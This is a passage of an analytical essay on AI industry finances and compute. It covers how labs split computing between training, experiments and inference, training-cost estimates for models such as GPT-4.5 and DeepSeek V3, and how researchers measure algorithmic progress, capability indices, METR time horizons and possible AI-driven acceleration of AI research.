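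An executive at the hedge fund Bridgewater said in December 2025 that the growing reliance on outside investors was "dangerous" and that there was a reasonable probability of a bubble soon (Reuters, *Bridgewater warns Big Tech’s reliance on external capital to fund AI boom*, 2025). One fear that has eased since then is that many data center loans would fall due at once, before the borrowers could repay or replace them. Long-term bonds like Beignet's have made this less likely, according to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), but GPUs still lose value faster than their leases run down.

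The reply to concerns about circular investment is that customers are paying. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year. Nolan reports that its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so its revenue covered its current computing bills. Circular investment cannot explain that result unless much of the revenue came from companies that Anthropic was paying.

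The price of computing is also evidence against a glut. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. If companies had built more than customers wanted, that price should have fallen.

This evidence is good for 2026 but does not settle whether revenue can grow 80 percent a year, or about 16 percent a quarter, until 2032. Anthropic grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. If its growth slowed by the same proportion again, it would fall to about 15 percent, just below what the industry needs. Anthropic may have grown more slowly because it could not get enough affordable computing, and if so, new data centers will help. But it also lost about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters to price cuts and discounts, which more computing would not fix.

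Van Nieuwerburgh thinks strong demand could support the construction, and does not say a crisis is imminent. The danger is that companies cannot reduce their obligations as quickly as customers can reduce their spending. Even if Anthropic could cancel every commitment that carries a condition or a termination right, it would still owe more than four times the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September.

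## How much of the computing goes to training

OpenAI spent about 7 percent of its 2024 computing budget on the training runs that produced its new models. About a quarter went to answering users, and the rest to research. Final training runs are now a minor use of a laboratory's chips, although people still call the largest AI sites training clusters and their owners designed several of them for enormous training runs.

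### Final runs, experiments and inference

Epoch AI derived the 2024 figures from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and recorded another $1 billion for research computing, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full cost of research computing at $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) computing at $5 billion. Inference cost $1.8 billion, not counting what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The documents dated from September, so the figures for the last months of the year were projections.

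Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs cost about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, failed runs, artificially generated training data and models that OpenAI never released.

OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 cost ten times as much as its final runs, well above the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues had estimated. One reason is that their estimate covered the work behind single models, while OpenAI's budget also covered research for later ones. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while engineers fix bugs, so the final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the computation than of the cost.

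In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these sums with the estimated cost of the models each company had released, allowing a quarter of a year between spending and release. They converted training compute into dollars like this:

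> Cost = training compute ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak reached × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At a quarter of that speed, a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The companies did not publish their chips' actual speed or rental price, so Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with random values from plausible ranges. In the median result, final runs made up 22.6 percent of MiniMax's R&D computing and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6 percent for OpenAI.

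The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 percent, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind those models. Z.ai's total covers rented computing but not the company's own machines. Still, even if the final runs cost twice the central estimate, they would make up less than half of either company's R&D computing.

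Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit it, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is correct.

R&D also cost more than inference at all four companies with usable figures:

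| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

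Epoch AI compiled the figures for the last three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the others. The OpenAI figures for 2025 come from leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified and Zitron described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The table counts OpenAI's "cost of revenue" payments as inference, which is only approximately right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead describes OpenAI's 2025 computing as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Computing that OpenAI rented from companies other than Microsoft may explain part of the difference.

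By either account, inference took a larger share at OpenAI in 2025 than in 2024. Its share has probably grown at Anthropic since then too. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the company's computing and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion, 4.3 times the figure for the same months of 2025, while its revenue grew 13-fold. Serving that many more customers must have taken much of the additional computing, but Anthropic's published total does not separate inference from research.

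### GPT-4.5

Most of the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs went to one model, GPT-4.5. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it had built a supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks the run lasted from about May to September at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The midpoints of these ranges (geometric means) give:

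> 63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 per chip-hour ≈ $390 million

The amortized method used for GPT-4 would probably give about half that amount. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would have used about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 12 times GPT-4's training compute.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at 15 times the price per token of GPT-4o, its standard model. In April it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers, and did so in July. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, and Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI originally hoped to call this model GPT-5.

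GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less computing.

### How reasoning models use computing

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. To train such a model, a lab starts with an ordinary language model and gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as math exercises or coding tasks. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training then adjusts its parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI had used the same method, reinforcement learning, to train its Dota program.

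Learning from a token takes about six operations per parameter, as in ordinary training. Generating a token takes only about two, because it needs no backward pass. If the model learned from every token it generated, generation would account for a quarter of the arithmetic. But it takes a larger share of the chips' time, because the model generates tokens one after another and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If chips reached 30 percent of peak speed while learning but only 5 percent while generating, generation would take two-thirds of the time. Much of this kind of training is therefore the same work as serving users, and a laboratory can do it on the same machines.

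The finished model also uses more computing for each answer. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^14 operations to write 500 tokens. If it writes 20,000 tokens, most of them for intermediate steps, it needs 40 times as many operations. The developer gets better answers without training a larger model, but pays for the extra computing every time someone asks a question.

Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which covers everything done to it afterwards. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training, a newer form of post-training, let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training could match $200 million of pre-training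 and $2 million of older post-training. The size of the reduction varies between tests of ability.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, the company had a limited supply of suitable problems, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Working with a smaller model let OpenAI release GPT-5 sooner and made the final run cheaper. Its total projected spending on R&D computing still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

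This kind of saving is temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of pre-training, it would catch up after eight months, and any further large increase would require a much larger total budget. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, similarly argued that large-scale pre-training was only on hold until reasoning training stopped offering such unusually good returns.

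### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched o1. Investors noticed that DeepSeek had reported a training cost of only $5.6 million for V3, the model on which it built R1. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

The figure was the rental value of one training run. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists 2.788 million H800-hours and assumes $2 an hour. This is credible, because V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The H800s could have done that in the reported time at about a third of the peak speed used above. That total is about a tenth of the computing that Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model, in line with the comparison in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).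 Epoch AI attributes V3's efficiency partly to technical improvements, including a better way of activating only part of the network for each token.

DeepSeek said in the same report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips. Aschenbrenner's figures imply a price of roughly $50,000 per H100, including its share of the server and network. At that price, a cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $100 million. If DeepSeek's final runs made up the same share of R&D computing as at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax, the R&D computing behind V3 would have cost $25–58 million. DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, but that figure excludes the cost of V3 itself.

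Comparing V3's $5.6 million with OpenAI's multibillion-dollar budget therefore made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was. V3 was still impressively cheap next to other final training runs, which are the fair comparison. DeepSeek also had the advantage of coming later. Denain and Wu point out that if most of a leader's budget goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

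### Lockwood's case against giant clusters

In May 2026 Lockwood, an engineer who had supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft, argued in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that the industry no longer needed such big machines. Lockwood (2026) generalizes from GPT-4.5, without naming it. The chips used to train it were among the first off the production line, and they failed in ways nobody had seen before. Specialists had to watch the run around the clock, and the chips cost money whether or not they were working.

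The model was also expensive to run. Lockwood infers from its price that each copy needed about 120 GPUs, whereas GPT-4o probably fitted on a single eight-GPU server. This estimate assumes that OpenAI earned the same margin on both models, but it could have set a high price to discourage use when chips were scarce.

Lockwood thinks OpenAI meanwhile trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older machine. The evidence is circumstantial, since it consists of the two models coming out only months apart and Microsoft not having mentioned a second giant cluster. Even so, users were much more excited about the reasoning model than the other one.

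Lockwood concludes that the huge sites now opening solve "a problem that no longer exists". Microsoft bought the land for Fairwater in 2023, just after GPT-4 showed that scaling laws held for very large models. By the time the buildings were ready, researchers had found better ways to improve models, and companies were finishing the sites mainly because they had already spent so much on them.

Lockwood does see one good use for a large cluster, which is to shorten training runs. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000, for the same number of GPU-hours. If the model turns out badly, its developers find out before they have lost weeks of work. In data on a couple of dozen production runs, Lockwood found that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days. He does not identify the developers, so the sample may not represent the few companies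 that train frontier models.

Other evidence supports Lockwood's account of 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. But money already spent can only explain why companies finish old projects, not why they keep ordering new sites. Experiments and inference can explain the new orders, because they need a great many chips, though not necessarily in one place.

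### The largest known runs

Large training runs also continued. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six, over a period that includes these years. Epoch AI's model counts list Grok 3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds the current record.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
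|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | more than 10^26 | more than 5 times |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2.6 × 10^26 | 12 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 45 times |

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more computing than GPT-4.5, and on these estimates it took almost four times as much. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, dates the return of notably larger models to late 2025, probably with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It suggests that their size suited the 100,000-chip clusters of 2024. If so, developers were still pursuing large models but were taking time to make use of new hardware.

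But the record has grown more slowly than the fivefold annual trend, rising about threefold a year from GPT-4 to Astra. Astra used less than twice as much computing as Grok 4, which came 14 months earlier. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a 6.5-fold increase in that time.

The slowdown may be real, or it may reflect missing data. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute, and many of these are the newest leading models. The seven models with the highest compute estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None is from Anthropic, although it trains some of the strongest models, so an unlisted run could easily have been larger than Astra's.

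Because laboratories stopped publishing details, nearly all the figures for recent frontier runs are outside estimates. The hardware method that OpenAI used in 2018 is still one of the two main methods of estimating compute, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, but for some models even the hardware is unknown. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. Estimates made this way are not independent evidence that more computing produces better scores. The totals in the stock-market filings and audited accounts are much more reliable, but they do not show the cost of any single run.

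Even the largest known training run does not need the largest known site. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of Colossus 2, could complete Astra's training run in three months. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done it in 16 days.

### Training across several sites

A training run can also use more than one site. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra on chips in multiple data centers. Microsoft plans to connect several Fairwater sites for "large-scale distributed training", according to a company statement that Lockwood quotes. Epoch AI lists using multiple sites as one way developers could keep increasing training compute once runs stop getting longer.

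Sites can divide the data among themselves as the chips in one cluster do, but they must then combine their updates over long distances. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves about 2 terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds to send at 10 terabits per second. This delay hardly matters if the chips compute for a minute between exchanges, but the run would take more than twice as long if they computed for only one second and had to wait for every transfer.

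Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Sites that only generate attempts at problems can send back text, which is tiny by comparison, and need updated parameters only occasionally.

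## What the spending has done for the pace of capability gains

Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, and developers also learn to get more performance from each operation. Effective compute combines the two. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

Its growth has three factors:

> 3.5 (spending) × 1.49 (computing per dollar) × 3 (better methods) ≈ 15.6

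Multiplying Epoch AI's growth rates for training costs and for chip performance per dollar gives the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Epoch AI also estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model to a third each year. The combined rate can't be stated more precisely than "about 15 times a year" because the individual rates cover slightly different periods.

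Because the factors multiply, their contributions are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude:

| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the final run | 3.5× | 0.54 | 46% |
| Computing per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 14% |
| Better methods | 3× | 0.48 | 40% |
| Effective compute | 15.6× | 1.19 | 100% |

By this count, higher spending accounts for a little less than half of the growth. That probably understates its role. Developing better methods also costs money, since most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Some methods also help only in large runs, so a developer has to spend more to benefit from them.

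### How researchers measure better methods

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which the penalties for a small model and for limited data shrink every year:

> Loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b × t)

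N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and t is time in years. The constants a and b measure how quickly methods improve. In the fitted model, the number of parameters needed to reach a given loss halves every (α ÷ a) × ln 2 years. The same calculation works for data.

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, so reductions in parameters and data multiply. If the parameters needed halved every 16 months and the data every 18 months, the compute needed would halve about every 8.5 months.

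As methods improved, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an estimated gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods were worth about 22,000 times as much computing, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, computing contributed 58 percent of the total gain, almost the same as the 60 percent for spending and chips in the table above.

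Ho and colleagues also compared specific pairs of models, and computing mattered even more in those cases. They attributed 93 percent of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3 to the larger model and dataset, and 7 percent to better methods. Across all the pairs, computing accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement.

The main weakness of these estimates is that developers adopted better methods and bought bigger computers at the same time, so a statistical fit can hardly separate their effects. The dataset contains no direct observation of a 22,000-fold saving. The method also counts improvements in data as improvements in algorithms, and it covers only pre-training, so it misses the gains from reasoning training.

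### Methods that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. The researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements individually changed the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

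They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. Together, the tested improvements, including the switch from LSTMs, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for innovations the team did not test, the total gain was less than 100 times.

Much of the missing gain appeared when the team trained models of different sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage keeps growing because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Extending the curves to the training compute of notable models in 2023 gives:

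> 352 (transformers) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's division of compute) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors account for 88 percent of this gain in orders of magnitude, and both help large runs far more than small ones. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have been equivalent to just 20 times as much computing, less than the 32 times that Moore's law alone would have provided.

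This makes the annual rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. A developer could adopt the modern transformer once, invent nothing afterwards, and train larger models every year. Its methods would seem to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an older transformer. Part of the 40 percent attributed to better methods in the table may therefore be the result of increased spending.

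The size of this effect is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, so a small error in the slope of a curve would greatly change the extrapolation. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. The reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, or 2.1 times a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow about 11-fold a year instead of 15-fold.

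### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. The resulting capabilities are difficult to measure over many years, because an ordinary benchmark (a standard test) can only compare models within a limited range of ability. Early GPT models would score zero on research-level mathematics, while later models get nearly everything right on tests that were once hard.

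Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score depends on its ability and on the difficulty of the benchmark:

> Score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model 0.55 units below that difficulty scores 25 percent, and one 0.55 units above it scores 75 percent.

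A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on benchmarks from each model's set. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend in the results comes from the scores.

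On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and checking how well each predicted the later part. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best forecast came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

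A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that labs have not focused on in their reasoning training. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The timing also counts slightly against the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. But such dates are imprecise. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also found one in 38 percent of tests on artificial data that contained none.

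A single score also doesn't show how models differ across tasks. Anthropic's models do better on a programming benchmark than their index scores predict, and worse on one that involves images. The index doesn't measure speed or price either, which matters for judging what the spending has achieved, because reasoning models get part of their higher scores by using more computation for every answer.

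### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures AI ability in a unit that is easier to understand: the time a task takes a skilled professional. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, from one-second choices to software projects that take many hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. AI models then tried each task about eight times.

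For each model, the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

> Chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it.

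GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days over that period (95 percent interval 166 to 240). More recent growth has been faster. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

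A horizon of 110 minutes did not mean that o3 could replace a programmer for two hours. When the required success rate was 80 percent, the models' horizons were four to six times shorter, which for o3 would be about 18 to 28 minutes. Models also did worse on messy tasks, such as those without clear feedback. Horizons also depend on which people are timed. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI results were consistent with the contractors' times.

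Equal growth in the time horizon does not always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes was near the bottom of this easier range, and o3's was well above it two years later.

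The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate as well.

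By early 2026, METR was also running out of difficult tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative.

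In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The exponential trend has continued for some abilities, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at programming.

### What ten times the computing buys

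One reading of this record is that each tenfold increase in training compute buys a fixed step in ability, and that steady spending growth has therefore produced steady progress. The ECI makes it possible to estimate the step. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Each generation used the same methods and data, so the differences within it should mainly reflect compute. On average:

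> Gain in ability = 0.168 × ln(increase in compute)

Ten times the compute adds 0.39 units on this scale, or about 9 points on the published one. The conversion uses the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is 0.84 units on this scale and 20 points on the published one. The three Llama generations give values from 7 to 11 points for the same increase in compute.

At this rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add about 6 points a year. That equals the entire trend for models without reasoning, which would mean that better methods contributed nothing. A likely explanation for this result is that the leading models' compute grew less than fivefold a year in that period.

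Individual models are a better test. This table compares their scores with GPT-4's and shows how much of the gain the rule would attribute to training compute:

| Model | Training compute compared with GPT-4 | Gain in ECI points | Gain expected from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 12 times | 11 | 10 |
| o3, April 2025 | less than 3 times | 21 | less than 5 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 24 times | 21 | 13 |
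| GPT-5, August 2025 | probably less than 12 times | 24 | less than 10 |

GPT-4.5, the only one of the four without reasoning training, fits the rule well. The others gained far more than the rule predicts from their training compute. Grok 4 used at least eight times as much compute as o3 and scored the same. GPT-5 came out a little over five months after GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher, probably with a smaller training run.

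These results favor a second explanation, that new methods account for the jumps. DeepSeek provides the clearest example, because it built its reasoning model R1 on V3. V3 scored 133 and R1 scored 140. By the rule, gaining those 7 points through pre-training would have taken about five times V3's compute, at an additional cost of more than $20 million. DeepSeek reported spending far less on the reasoning training, $294,000, though that figure excludes the experiments behind it and R1 also needs more computing per answer.

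More spending did not reliably produce jumps in capability, even as labs scaled up reinforcement learning. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because labs were greatly expanding this kind of training and several had completed training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Progress was only somewhat faster than before. The length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, was doubling every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

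Still, the table compares only training compute. It leaves out the money spent on finding the new methods and on running the finished models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in the year it released its first reasoning model.

Whether a fixed gain in ability is a poor return also depends on how the gain is measured. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly linearly with ability. By their formula, the 0.39-unit gain in ability from a tenfold increase in compute makes the time horizon about four times as long. If a model that can do tasks four times as long is worth ten times as much to customers, the spending pays off.

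### Evidence from chips and budgets

The best test of whether spending causes progress would be to change a lab's computing budget and keep everything else the same. Nobody has run that experiment, but a few cases come close enough to be informative.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that its model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index because of more computing and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind knows more about the model than any outsider, but it spends heavily on computing and so has a reason to say that the spending works. Computing and organizational investment also increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

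The Chinese lab Moonshot could instead lose computing power, because a US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast suggests that Moonshot considers computing power a major limit on its progress, though less frequent releases could each bring a larger improvement.

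The short lead of the richest labs seems to suggest the opposite. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. The gap was similar for an earlier version, Kimi K3, which scored 157 on the ECI in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level four months before. Epoch AI estimated a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

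If spending determined ability, companies with much smaller budgets should be further behind. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D computing in the first half of 2025. At that rate, its yearly budget was about 1/29 of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D computing in 2025. Suppose that both companies had equally good methods, that their training runs differed by the same factor, and that the leader's effective compute grew 15.6-fold a year. Z.ai's lag would then be:

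> ln(29) ÷ ln(15.6) ≈ 1.2 years, or about 15 months

Its GLM-4.6 model scored 141 in September 2025. OpenAI's o1 had passed that score in December 2024, so the actual lag was nine months.

Followers close part of the gap by copying the leaders' discoveries, and methods keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier. A small budget can therefore buy the abilities that the frontier had a year earlier, but this is weak evidence of how quickly the frontier would have moved if the leaders had also had small budgets.

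### AI that speeds up AI research

A third interpretation is that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. If so, progress could speed up without a matching increase in training budgets.

The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusually broad access to study the question. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused just over half of the increase, it would account for a little over a quarter of the doubled pace.

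Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR and Anthropic's researchers also agreed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public ECI scores show a similar speedup. Anthropic's best score rose from 127 in February 2024 to 147 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose 1.7 times as fast, at about 22 points a year, to reach 162 in June 2026. This comparison depends on which models mark the start and end of each period, and it doesn't show what caused the speedup. Anthropic's computing bill had also more than quadrupled in a year.

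Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the lab's internal index had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The accounts are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed within weeks or they refer to different kinds of help.

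METR's November tests suggest that AI research still needs human judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A lab can use AI to write and run more experiments, but if AI is poor at deciding which ones are worth running, the researchers' judgment will limit the gain.

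Automated research also needs computing power. AI agents run on the same kinds of chips that serve customers' requests, and running the experiments they propose takes additional chips. A company that can afford many agents but few experiments would soon have a long list of untested ideas. Even if AI now drives much of the acceleration, larger computing budgets may make that possible.

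## How long the growth can last

Analysts have predicted an end to this growth since 2018. Most of them compared the cost of the largest training run with the most that anyone could pay:

> Years left = log₁₀(spending limit ÷ cost today) ÷ growth in cost, in orders of magnitude per year

Because costs grow exponentially, a much higher limit would prolong the growth only slightly. If costs triple every year, a limit ten times as high adds about two years.

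### Carey's $200 billion experiment

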